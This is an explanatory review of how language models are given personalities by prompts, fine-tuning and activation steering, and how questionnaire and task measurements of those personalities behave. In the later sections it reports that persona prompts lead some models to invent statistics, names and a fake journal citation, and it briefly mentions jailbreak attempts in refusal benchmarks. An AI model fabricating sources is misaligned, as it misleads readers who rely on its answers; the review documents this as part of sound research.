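# Giving language models a personality by prompt or by fine-tuning: effects on performance, consistency and user trust

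## What a model's personality is and how it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write in a recognisable manner. Developers can make a model warmer, blunter or more careful through written instructions or extra training, and users can do something similar with a line at the start of a chat. Researchers describe the result in terms from human personality psychology and have borrowed that field's tests.

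In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B how strongly it agreed with the statement "I feel little concern for others." They used two prompts that differed only in the name of the television character the model was told to answer as and the series he came from. Answering as Tony Soprano, a mob boss, the model disagreed and said that family and friends matter, even if he doesn't always show it. Answering as Logan Roy, a media patriarch, it strongly agreed and explained that he tends to put his own interests first.

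*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) defines human personality as "characteristic patterns of thought, feeling, and behavior". Nobody can observe thought or feeling in a chatbot's output, so the definition for a model has to be narrower. A model's personality is a recurring pattern in how it writes, judges and chooses, described in the words used for human character, with no claim about inner experience. A trait is one dimension of personality, such as extraversion, on which a model can score high or low. A persona is the character a model presents, which may be its default assistant or an assigned role such as "cardiologist". The role fixes an occupation but leaves most traits open, such as whether the cardiologist is shy. Conditioning is any step that makes a model show a chosen personality.

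### Where conditioning acts

A language model predicts what comes next from the text so far. It computes this prediction using its weights, billions of numbers fixed during training. In the process, each layer produces a long list of intermediate numbers called activations. Conditioning can therefore act on the prompt, the weights or the activations.

The prompt is the easiest to change. Developers usually put the instructions in a system prompt, which comes before the conversation. A role prompt assigns an occupation or identity, while a trait prompt describes the level of one or more traits. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) made models less conscientious with a self-description that begins "I'm extremely unsure, extremely messy, extremely irresponsible" and adds seven similar adjectives.

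A model can be given a personality through its weights by training it further. For *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) assembled 100,000 dialogues that show how people with different traits express themselves. The dialogues are meant for training models with methods such as supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses.

Activation steering leaves both the prompt and the weights alone and edits the activations while the model runs. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, took text from *BIG5-CHAT* with high and low labels for each trait, ran it through a model and recorded the activations at a given layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

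v = (mean activation on high-trait text − mean activation on low-trait text) ÷ (length of that difference)

During generation they add the vector to the current activation h with a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Suppose activations had only two numbers. If high-extraversion text averages (3, 1) and low-extraversion text averages (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0) and the steering vector is (1, 0). With α = 0.5, an activation of (2, 4) becomes (2.5, 4). A negative α pushes towards introversion. The arithmetic is the same for real activations, which have thousands of numbers, though Bhandari and colleagues also combine vectors from several layers and clean them up before use.

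Researchers choose the strength α by trial and error. It has to be large enough to have an effect without ruining the text, so Bhandari and colleagues looked for the highest strength that kept average fluency at 3.5 or better on a five-point scale. Frising and Balcells, who got their vectors by regression on the trait scores of 406 fictional characters, found that the output became gibberish when α was above 0.4 or below −0.4. Values of α from different papers can't be compared directly, because the effect of α depends on the length of the vector it multiplies.

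Frising and Balcells describe training as robust but resource-intensive, and prompting as brittle but needing few resources. They hoped steering would fall between the two. In their tests, steering changed which statements the model picked from a list, but it had little influence on open-ended writing or when the prompt contained other context. It is also unclear whether steering can change one trait alone. Frising and Balcells found nearly independent directions for the five traits they studied, whereas Bhandari and colleagues found that the traits share a smaller common space, which would make it harder to strengthen one without changing the others.

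### The Big Five and the Myers-Briggs types

Those five traits are the Big Five, the standard set in personality psychology. They came out of the dictionary. As Fitz and colleagues recount, the psychologists Allport and Odbert classified nearly 18,000 English words for personal characteristics in 1936, on the idea that the differences people care about end up in their language. Later researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding ratings that rise and fall together, and arrived at five broad groups:

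- openness: curiosity and a taste for new ideas
- conscientiousness: order, diligence and reliability
- extraversion: sociability and energy
- agreeableness: cooperation and concern for others
- neuroticism: proneness to anxiety and low mood (some tests reverse this one and call it emotional stability)

Each trait is a continuum, and most people fall somewhere in the middle. An alternative list, HEXACO, adds a sixth dimension, honesty–humility, which better predicts antisocial behaviour.

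Some language-model studies use the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into 16 types by four either-or choices: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), for instance, bases its steering vectors on Carl Jung's theory, from which the types derive. Psychologists object that the test splits continuous traits into two categories. Someone near the middle of a scale can switch type by answering one or two questions differently. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* cites an experiment in which only 47% of participants got the same full type when retested after five weeks.

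*Mind to move*, a study of runners that used the Myers-Briggs test, cites more favourable figures, with 84 to 96% agreement on each of the four choices over four weeks and a median of 90%. But a type combines all four choices. If each had 90% agreement and changed independently, about a third of people would get a different type within a month. The Myers-Briggs Company, which publishes the test, replies that it identifies preferences and does not measure traits. That may be a fair defence in a careers workshop, but it is less help to a researcher who wants to know how much warmer a model became, because a type doesn't show the degree of a trait.

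Myers-Briggs and the Big Five overlap. *Healthy Lifestyle Behavior, Goal Setting, and Personality among Older Adults*, a review of health behaviour, reports that feeling (as opposed to thinking) is associated with agreeableness, judging with conscientiousness, and intuition with openness. Myers-Briggs has no equivalent of neuroticism, so a study that relies on its types cannot detect that a model has become more anxious in tone.

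### Questionnaires, raters and tasks

Most studies measure personality by questionnaire. The model rates each statement, usually from 1 to 5, and the researcher averages the ratings for each trait. *FATE-5* (2026) names the usual questionnaires, including the Big Five Inventory, the NEO Five-Factor Inventory and the longer IPIP-NEO, which is in the public domain. Questionnaires are easy to run, and researchers can compare the results with plenty of human data. But they only record how a model describes itself, and *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found a mismatch between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour. Many items also presuppose a body or a social life, so a statement such as "I like to go to parties" has no obvious true answer for a chatbot.

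Researchers can use a text classifier or a second language model to rate what a model writes, rather than asking the model about itself. These ratings are closer to what users see, but they measure only the wording, so a reply can score high on agreeableness even if its advice is harsh or wrong. Ratings and questionnaire results can also differ for the same conversation. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models' self-reports barely changed between the sixth and eighteenth turns, while observer ratings of the strongly marked personas fell.

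Behavioural tasks give the model a choice, say between a sure sum and a gamble, and count how often it picks each option. They come closest to measuring the behaviour people worry about, but each task covers only a narrow range of it. The way the options are presented can also bias the results. If the gamble is always labelled B, a model that simply favours B will appear to prefer risk. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found that this kind of bias affects behavioural tasks even more than questionnaires.

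### Scoring a questionnaire

Questionnaire designers guard against the same bias with reverse-keyed items, where agreement means less of the trait. For example, agreeing with "I feel little concern for others" lowers the agreeableness score. On a five-point scale, the scorer subtracts the answer to a reverse-keyed item from 6. The table shows scores on an invented four-item extraversion test for two imaginary models.

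| Item | Keying | Model A picks | Counts as | Model B picks | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I start conversations with strangers. | forward | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I enjoy being the centre of attention. | forward | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I prefer to stay in the background. | reverse | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Small talk tires me. | reverse | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **Extraversion (mean)** | | | **3.75** | | **3.00** |

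Model B agreed with every statement, including ones that contradict each other. If the test had included only the first two items, both models would have scored 4 and looked equally outgoing.

Meyer and colleagues separate the trait from the habit of agreeing with two short formulas. Let F be the mean raw answer to the forward items, R the mean raw answer to the reverse-keyed items, and 3 the midpoint of the scale:

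trait = 3 + (F − R) ÷ 2

bias = (F + R) ÷ 2 − 3

Model A has F = 4 and R = 2.5, which gives a trait score of 3.75 and a bias of 0.25. Model B has F = 4 and R = 4, which gives a trait score at the midpoint and a bias of 1.

Balanced keying does not prevent the order or wording of the items from changing a model's score. Suppose the researcher moves "Small talk tires me" to the top of the list. With no earlier sociable answers in its context, Model A now picks 4, and with that answer in context it gives only a 3 to the item about being the centre of attention. Its score drops from 3.75 to 3.25. If the researcher instead keeps the original order but rewrites "I prefer to stay in the background" as "I let others take the lead", the model might pick 3 where it had picked 2, for a score of 3.50.

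In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave open models two standard personality questionnaires in 250 random question orders. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters (weights), answers to individual questions varied between runs with a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. A trait score averages several answers, so it may well vary less. Order mattered only when earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation, so asking each question in a new conversation should avoid this effect. It does not solve the problem of wording. The largest models' answers varied more across 100 paraphrases of each question than under reordering alone. Letting models reason step by step before answering also made them less consistent.

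*Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) tried three prompts with the same meaning and got significantly different scores from the same model. *CAPE* (2025) tests five sources of inconsistency, including the order of the answer options and the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. According to the survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), scores on TRAIT, a test designed for language models, depend little on option order. But when Tosato and colleagues rewrote their questionnaires to suit a chatbot, they found about as much variation as before.

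### Whether the scores are valid

Serapio-García and colleagues make the most thorough case that a questionnaire score can mean something for a model. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, presenting each item in its own prompt so that the order of items could not affect the answers. To vary a single model's responses, they combined 50 short biographies ("I like to remodel homes") with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the answer scale, which gave 1,250 response profiles per model.

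They then applied the checks that psychologists apply to a new test. A scale is reliable if its items agree with each other. It has convergent validity if, for example, its extraversion scores are similar to those from a different extraversion test, and discriminant validity if those scores track extraversion more closely than they track other traits, such as agreeableness. For criterion validity, they checked whether the model's scores correlate with the same things as people's scores do, such as agreeableness with lower aggression.

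Models trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions, failed. The average correlation between two tests of the same trait was 0.05 for the basic 62-billion-parameter PaLM, 0.87 for the instruction-trained model of the same size, and 0.90 for the largest PaLM variant and GPT-4o. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. It claims only that measurements are reliable and valid for some models "under specific prompting configurations".

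Serapio-García and colleagues also checked the questionnaires against free text. They gave the largest model of each family 2,250 trait prompts, had it write social media posts, and ran the posts through a personality classifier. Questionnaire scores and classifier ratings correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. This is good evidence that trait prompts affect both questionnaire answers and free text, but weaker evidence that a questionnaire predicts how a model behaves without a trait prompt, because the same prompts, many of them extreme, moved both scores together.

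Models' answers resemble people's much less when researchers compare models with one another. Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item IPIP-NEO questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. People who agree with the forward items of a scale tend to disagree with its reverse-keyed items, so the two averages correlate negatively, between −0.69 and −0.82 depending on the trait. Among the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Models that agreed with "I worry about things" also tended to agree with "I keep my cool". Meyer and colleagues estimate that this response bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% of the variation between people. Proprietary models, including GPT-5.4, showed less of this bias than open models but more than the average person.

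Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 244 models in *Personality Without Persons?* (2026). Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits were so highly correlated that they amounted to a single trait.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies compared different things. Serapio-García and colleagues mostly studied how biographies and prompts changed the personality of a single model, and showed that good tests detect those changes. Meyer and colleagues compared different models in their default state and explicitly excluded persona prompting. Together, the results seem to suggest that a questionnaire could be a decent way to measure how far a prompt has shifted one model, but a poor way to decide which of two models is more extraverted.

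### Default profiles and the baseline

As a group, language models have something like a default personality profile. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, a release of 4 November 2026, describes a comparison of seven language models with 70 people. The psychologists Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff gave the people and the models questionnaires and open-ended questions in German, testing each model ten times. The models' answers were fairly stable across repetitions and showed more conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability than the people's. Ten human raters who read the answers to the open-ended questions also gave the models' texts higher scores on every trait studied, most clearly on emotional stability.

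Agreement between a questionnaire and human readers lends some support to both measurements, because the two methods have different weaknesses. However, the 70 texts came from only seven models, ranging from ChatGPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5, with none from 2026.

Other studies found similar profiles. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found low-to-moderate neuroticism in all four models and both agent systems it tested. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models score higher on attractive traits and lower on unattractive ones. Training is a likely cause, since Zierahn and colleagues found that models' scores shifted towards socially desirable traits after instruction training. A habit of agreeing with questionnaire items could not produce this profile by itself, because it would raise scores for both anxiety and kindness on any scale without reverse-keyed items.

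Because the default is not neutral, studies of conditioning report effects as changes from the same model's unconditioned baseline. Fitz and colleagues report the percentage-point change in a model's test scores when a trait prompt is added. They warn against using a "medium" prompt as the baseline. A model that scores 4.4 out of 5 on conscientiousness by default loses more than a point when instructed to be neither high nor low, so the medium prompt also changes the model's personality.

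The baseline also separates the persona's effect from the model's ability. Suppose a cheerful persona lowers one model's accuracy on exam questions from 88% to 84% and raises a weaker model's from 71% to 72%. The stronger model still scores 12 points higher with the persona, but it is the only one whose accuracy fell, by 4 points.

Subtraction also helps with questionnaires. If a model leans towards agreement by the same amount in both conditions, that lean cancels out of the difference, even on a test without reverse-keyed items. It no longer cancels if the conditioning changes the lean. A prompt that makes a model "extremely agreeable" could easily do that, and on a test without reverse-keyed items, the extra agreement would show up as a change in whatever trait the test is meant to measure.

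## Setting a personality by prompt, and its effect on the work done

Trait prompts like "extremely agreeable" follow a recipe. Serapio-García and colleagues started from 70 adjectives that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had linked to the Big Five by analysing people's ratings. Words for one end of a trait have opposites at the other end. Serapio-García and colleagues matched them to the five traits and to 30 narrower facets, such as anxiety within neuroticism. Some facets had too few words, so a trained psychometrician wrote more, which brought the list to 104. These are some of the pairs:

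| Trait | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | uncreative | creative |
| Conscientiousness | lazy | hardworking |
| Extraversion | silent | talkative |
| Agreeableness | uncooperative | cooperative |
| Neuroticism | easygoing | anxious |

Qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" then set the level, turning each pair of adjectives into a scale. Serapio-García and colleagues use nine levels. *LMLPA* (2024), a method for assessing personality in models' language, uses five: very talkative, a bit talkative, neither talkative nor silent, a bit silent, and very silent.

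The adjectives then go into a self-description. Fitz and colleagues introduce theirs with "For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description" and put the whole passage before every test question. For a mildly outgoing assistant, the description might be "I'm a bit talkative, a bit energetic, a bit bold." For a very outgoing one, "extremely" replaces "a bit".

Developers benefit from reading the adjective lists before using them. *LMLPA* lists "calm", "relaxed" and "stable" in the "positive" column for neuroticism, so a developer who took "positive" to mean more of the trait would build the opposite personality.

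In 11 of the 12 models that Serapio-García and colleagues tested, questionnaire scores closely followed the level in the prompt, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 (1 would mean a perfect order). But rank correlation doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, so a model could put all nine levels in the right order even if its score rose only from 2.9 to 3.1. Ideally the score would rise by 4 points, from 1 at the lowest level to 5 at the highest, but only the larger models clearly separated the two extremes. Traits that the prompt didn't mention mostly stayed the same, though conscientiousness and neuroticism changed somewhat.

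### Examples, roles and presets

Adjectives in a personality prompt can be interpreted in different ways. A "very talkative" assistant could give long answers or ask a lot of questions back. A developer can make the meaning clear by adding worked examples to the prompt, which are sample questions with replies in the intended voice. Chang, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *A Review on Shaping Chatbot Personalities via Large Language Models*, warn that tone and style can become inconsistent without examples. Badly chosen examples cause other problems, such as replies that are too specific or irrelevant. If the only sample reply for a shop's chatbot apologises for a late parcel, the chatbot may also apologise to customers who have no complaint.

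A role prompt can be as short as "You are a lawyer", which brings in the occupation's vocabulary and priorities. Developers can also add traits to the role, as in "a patient but slightly blunt physics tutor".

In a consumer product, the company writes the prompt and the user picks from a menu. As of September 2026, an OpenAI help page for ChatGPT lists a default style and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji. Users can set warmth to More, Default or Less with any personality. The menu choice is only one of several layers of text that reach the model, and a saved memory or an instruction in the chat can weaken or override it.

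Companies don't always publish the wording behind a preset, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reprints part of the system prompt for Nerdy, a preset that the company retired in March 2026. The excerpt opens with a role and some adjectives: "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human." "Unapologetically" intensifies the description, as "extremely" does in a trait prompt. The next sentence asks for passionate enthusiasm about subjects including truth, philosophy and the scientific method. The prompt also gives a rule of behaviour, "You must undercut pretension through playful use of language," and an outlook in which the world is strange and the model must acknowledge, analyse and enjoy its strangeness. Finally, the model should take on weighty subjects without becoming self-serious.

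There are no worked examples in the excerpt, although OpenAI cut text in two places. What stands out is how much of it goes beyond tone. Playful language is a matter of wording, but a model that must promote critical thinking and dwell on how strange the world is will probably put different things in its answers. (Training for this preset also spread some of its verbal habits to chats that didn't use it.)

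According to the help page, a personality changes only how ChatGPT communicates, not its capabilities or safety rules. A request for code or an email draft should get a reply that suits the task, whatever the preset. However, OpenAI's guide for developers, *Shaping your agent's personality*, says that personality instructions also help control "decision-making style".

The help page's sample replies suggest that style and content are hard to separate. In one example, a user who has waited an hour for a reply to a message asks, "Am I overthinking this?" The reply under the Friendly preset is "Probably," while the reply under the Efficient preset is that the user can't conclude anything without more data. One reply per preset is weak evidence, because a model can answer the same question differently under the same preset. Researchers have tested this more thoroughly with role prompts.

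### Expert roles and correct answers

Guides to prompt writing often recommend giving the model a role that fits the question. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of this advice in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They tried 162 roles on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, using nine open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Of the roles, 112 were occupations and the rest were social roles such as mother or friend. Some prompts gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others to its audience ("You are talking to a lawyer"). The control prompt contained only the question.

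No role did significantly better than the control. Most made no difference, and a few did worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question beat roles that didn't, but by only 0.4 percentage points in accuracy. Prompts that gave the audience a role did slightly better than those that gave the model one, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the model draws on the expertise of the character it plays.

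Zheng and colleagues also used the answer key to pick the best role for each question, and accuracy rose significantly. Chance can produce much the same result. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a four-option question and guesses afresh with each of the 162 roles. The chance that every guess is wrong is 0.75 to the power of 162, which is practically zero, so at least one role will almost certainly give the right answer. Real answers vary much less than that, but picking the best role afterwards still overstates how much roles help. A fairer test is whether anyone can pick the right role in advance. Zheng and colleagues tried several methods, including trained classifiers. Most were barely better than choosing a role at random, and on the Qwen model they were worse.

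*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". If a persona were just another way of wording the prompt, the two sets should produce similar variation in the results, but the personas produced more in all seven models and all five datasets. So in these older models, a role changed the answers but did not reliably improve them.

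Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, asked what a persona ought to do. An expert persona should at least not hurt. A detail that has nothing to do with the task, such as a name, should make no difference at all. They turned both expectations into measures:

advantage = accuracy with the persona − accuracy without a persona

robustness = the lowest advantage among the irrelevant personas

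Suppose a model gets 80% of maths problems right without a persona, 81% as Alexander, 79% as Fatima and 74% as Gustavo. Its robustness score is −6 points (74 − 80), but it should be zero.

One study tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas did no significant harm on 78 to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert, but this is a lenient measure because it counts every task where nothing changed. Llama 3.1 70B gained the most, improving on 37% of tasks when it played a specialist chosen for each question. Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks when it played very narrow specialists and improved on only half as many.

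The specialist personas chosen for each question did better on average than fixed ones such as "expert in math", whose small benefit was not significant. Another model wrote the specialist personas after seeing the question, so one such as an expert in the "properties of the ceiling function" may have helped by hinting at the solution, which has little to do with personality.

Irrelevant details in a persona are more worrying. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models one of 12 names or one of six favourite colours, and accuracy sometimes dropped by almost 30 percentage points. The names or colours made a significant difference on 14 to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and usually lowered accuracy. Part of this apparent harm comes from measuring the worst case, since the worst of 12 names will tend to look bad even if the differences are random. But names and colours also lowered accuracy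 on average in a separate regression that didn't use the worst case. Larger models were no more robust to these details than smaller ones.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried two ways to stop irrelevant persona attributes from affecting the quality of a model's answers. They either told the model that these attributes should not affect quality, or had it answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character. Both methods reduced the effect in models with at least 70 billion parameters but made smaller models perform worse. The nine models tested all date from 2024, and newer ones may be less affected by such details. Many companies give their assistant a name, so it would be useful to know whether the problem persists.

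### Gains on some tasks, losses on others

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, think the evidence on persona prompts is mixed because it combines different kinds of task. A model picks up facts in its first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. It learns tone, format and when to refuse in a later stage, when it also learns to follow prompts. They suggest that a persona prompt strengthens what the model learned in the later stage but interferes with recalling facts.

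One study tested 12 personas, each in three lengths, on six models. On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. A "Safety Monitor" persona, however, worked better when it was longer. Its longest version raised refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to talk a model into harmful replies, from 53.2% to 70.9%, about twice the gain from the shortest. Simple reasoning could also get worse with a persona. Without one, Mistral 7B correctly calculated the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35 in 36. With a maths expert persona, it counted nine ways to roll less than 3, when there is only one.

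The results for individual models only partly match the paper's title. Hu and colleagues report full scores for three ordinary chat models and two reasoning models, which have extra training in step-by-step problem solving. Expert personas lowered MMLU accuracy in all five. In the three chat models, they also raised refusals and lowered scores for maths, coding and humanities on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that another language model marks out of 10. Writing scores, which personas supposedly improve, rose by only 0.10 in Qwen2.5 7B and fell by 0.15 in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.60 in Mistral 7B. Mistral got worse in all eight MT-Bench categories, and its average dropped from 8.74 to 7.16. The evidence that personas "improve alignment" is therefore good for refusals but poor for writing.

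With expert personas, Llama's score on the social science questions in MMLU fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% or so that guessing would get on these four-option questions. This suggests that something besides lost knowledge lowered the score. The persona may have changed the format of the replies so that the scoring program misread them, in which case some of the apparent loss of knowledge is a formatting problem.

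The loss also doesn't depend much on which persona the model plays. Qwen scored 71.7% on MMLU with no persona, 69.0% with the matching expert, and an average of 66.9% across all 12 personas, most of which had nothing to do with the question. Llama scored higher on average across the personas (49.1%) than with the matching expert (46.3%).

If personas help on some requests and hurt on others, they can be used selectively. Hu and colleagues built a system called PRISM to do this. The model writes questions suited to each persona and answers each one with and without the persona. It then compares the two answers twice, swapping their order, and the persona's answer has to win both times. The model learns from the winning answers to produce the same quality without the persona text, using a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that can be switched on and off. A separate gate learns which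 questions benefit and turns the adapter on only for those.

On a combined scale of 0 to 100, PRISM raised Qwen's score from 71.8 to 73.5 and Llama's from 67.5 to 70.3. MMLU accuracy was practically unchanged because the gate left most knowledge questions to the original model. In Qwen, it turned the adapter on for only about 6% of MMLU questions, compared with 73 to 78% of the safety prompts. In the two reasoning models, it hardly ever turned the adapter on. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters except one mixture-of-experts model, which was not tested with PRISM. The approach makes sense for larger models too, but how much they would benefit is unknown.

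Expert roles can also improve one quality of a model's answers and worsen another, leaving the average rating almost unchanged. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, with and without expert roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. In the most careful condition, a search produced a shortlist from 38 roles and another model chose the best fit. The average rating was 4.390 without a role and 4.382 with roles chosen this way, but depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55.

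The loss of clarity is unsurprising, since Xiao and colleagues wrote the role prompts to encourage professional terminology. Whether a role is worth that loss depends on the question. Answers with a role scored slightly higher on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain when climbing stairs (4.40 against 4.38 on a five-point scale), but lower on requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation (4.32 against 4.44). Both differences are small, but someone who wants a plain explanation is probably better off without an expert role.

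### Role prompts on tasks from real conversations

Benchmark questions poorly represent how people use role prompts. Someone who asks for feedback "like a professor" wants a certain kind of feedback, which can't be checked against an answer key. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took such requests from two public collections of real chats, ShareGPT90K and WildChat. They kept conversations in which the user assigned a role and then asked for something substantial, but left out requests that depended on the role. They then made two versions of each request, one with the role and one without, keeping the task the same. In one pair, the only difference is the phrase "as a data scientist".

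Both versions also contain the same one to three rules that a program can check, such as a word count, a required keyword or a ban on commas. After the tested model replies, another model, Qwen3.5-397B, generates the user's follow-up questions, for a conversation of three to five turns. Eight models each completed about 1,340 pairs.

Qualities that a program can't check need a judge. For each request and each quality, a language model writes three to seven yes/no questions, working from the version without the role. Qwen3.5-397B then checks both replies against the same list. The share of items passed becomes a score from 1 to 5:

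score = 1 + 4 × (items passed ÷ items that apply)

In the table, expert depth means reasoning beyond a generic explanation, and procedure means a complete, usable result, such as a plan with no steps missing. Non-fabrication means adding no unsupported statistics, citations or names. The first three columns show the change, in points, when the request includes the role. The last column shows the share of replies that obeyed every rule, first without the role and then with it.

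| Model | Expert depth | Procedure | Non-fabrication | Obeyed every rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.81 | +13.74 | −2.45 | 76.9% → 52.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.45 | +12.50 | −1.60 | 80.3% → 53.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +19.61 | +12.51 | +0.05 | 80.3% → 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.27 | +16.08 | −0.67 | 84.5% → 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.70 | +10.24 | +0.91 | 78.4% → 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.22 | −4.70 | −0.95 | 74.9% → 58.0% |
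| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.54 | +3.85 | −1.59 | 89.4% → 60.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.02 | +3.83 | −0.84 | 89.0% → 58.9% |

To get the points in the first three columns, Ji and colleagues divide the change in score by 5, although a scale from 1 to 5 has a range of only 4. The smallest Qwen model's gain of 0.990 in depth therefore appears as 19.8 points, but the share of checklist items passed rose by about 25 percentage points.

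#### Following explicit rules

The clearest result, in the last column, is that strict instruction-following fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. A program checks whether the rules were followed, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste. With a role in the request, the odds of obeying a rule were about an eighth of the odds without one. Longer replies don't explain the drop, since adjusting for length moved that ratio only from 0.124 to 0.127. Adding the role lowered the models' scores from between 75 and 89% to between 52 and 60%, so the models that had been best at following rules tended to lose the most.

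In one example, a user asks for a regular expression (a search pattern for text) that finds German mentions of a 13th-month salary, and forbids commas in the response. Without a role, the model gives only the pattern and passes. As an "analyst", it introduces the pattern, explains it and adds a note on usage. The note mentions the ban, but only the pattern is free of commas. The explanation contains four, so the reply fails. An analyst would explain their work, and the more a model explains, the harder it is to follow a rule that covers every sentence. Compliance fell most for rules of that kind, such as forbidden words and length limits, and less for rules about titles and section labels.

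This result seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, who list following a format among the things that personas improve, but the two groups measured different things. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a judge model gave credit for well-organised answers, which can still break a ban on commas. The result from Ji and colleagues matters more to a developer whose software needs output in an exact format.

#### Depth and procedure

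The gains vary much more between models. Depth rose by 18 to 20 points in the Qwen models, 11 in Gemini 3 Flash and 8 in GPT-5.4. Llama's gain of 1 point was not statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't change in depth and got worse at procedure.

Replies with a role tended to be longer, and a longer reply is more likely to meet items on a checklist. Ji and colleagues write in the abstract that the gains "survive length control", which is true, but the gains are much smaller. Among pairs of similar length, the Qwen models' average gain in depth was 0.46 on the five-point scale, down from 0.97, and a regression that adjusts for length gives 0.36. Ji and colleagues report this check only for the Qwen family, where length increased most.

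The choice of judge matters too. Qwen3.5-397B scored the replies, played the user and was one of the eight models under test, and the biggest gains were in its own family. Three people who scored 100 pairs agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other. Ji and colleagues had four models rescore 200 of the pairs Qwen had scored. All four scored procedure higher with the role, by 0.49 to 0.63. Qwen, Gemini and GPT judges scored depth 0.28 to 0.37 higher, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored it only 0.05 higher. The original judge's figure for depth on this sample was 0.35, compared with 0.96 for the same model on the full set. It seems fairly clear that the role increases depth, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the requests and the judge.

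#### Made-up details

Ji and colleagues also write in the abstract that personas increase "unsupported real-world specificity". The table supports this only modestly. Non-fabrication scores fell in six models, by at most 2.45 points, and five of the six falls were statistically significant. The score was flat in Qwen3.5-35B and rose slightly but significantly in GPT-5.4. In the Qwen models, the average fall disappeared after adjustment for length. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the problem as a by-product of longer, more detailed replies. An invented statistic is just as bad for the reader in a long reply, but the link with length suggests that asking for shorter answers might help.

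A second piece of evidence looks stronger. When a judge had to choose between replies with and without the role on non-fabrication, the reply with the role won only 22 to 36% of the time. However, a win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning reply was. The comparison also covers only six models, excluding GPT-5.4, the one that improved.

The measure has its own limits. Nobody checked whether the details were true, so a correct statistic counts as a failure if nothing in the conversation supports it, while a refusal gets full marks. In one pair, the user asks for a medical case study with references to images. Without a role, the model declines and scores 5 for non-fabrication and 1 for depth. As a "Medical Researcher", it writes the case study, scores 5 for depth and makes up a journal article by "Smith" and "Doe". The role made the model more likely to invent things here, but the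 pair still adds to the average gain in expertise.

#### Why later turns are harder to interpret

On the first turn, the two requests differ only in the role, so the replies can be compared directly. After that, the conversations diverge. Suppose the "cardiologist" mentions a drug in its first reply, and the simulated user asks about the dose. The reply without a role is more general, so the user asks for an example. By the second turn, the two assistants are answering different questions, and each also has its own earlier reply in its context. If the "cardiologist" then invents a figure, the cause might be the role, the drug it had already mentioned or the question about the dose.

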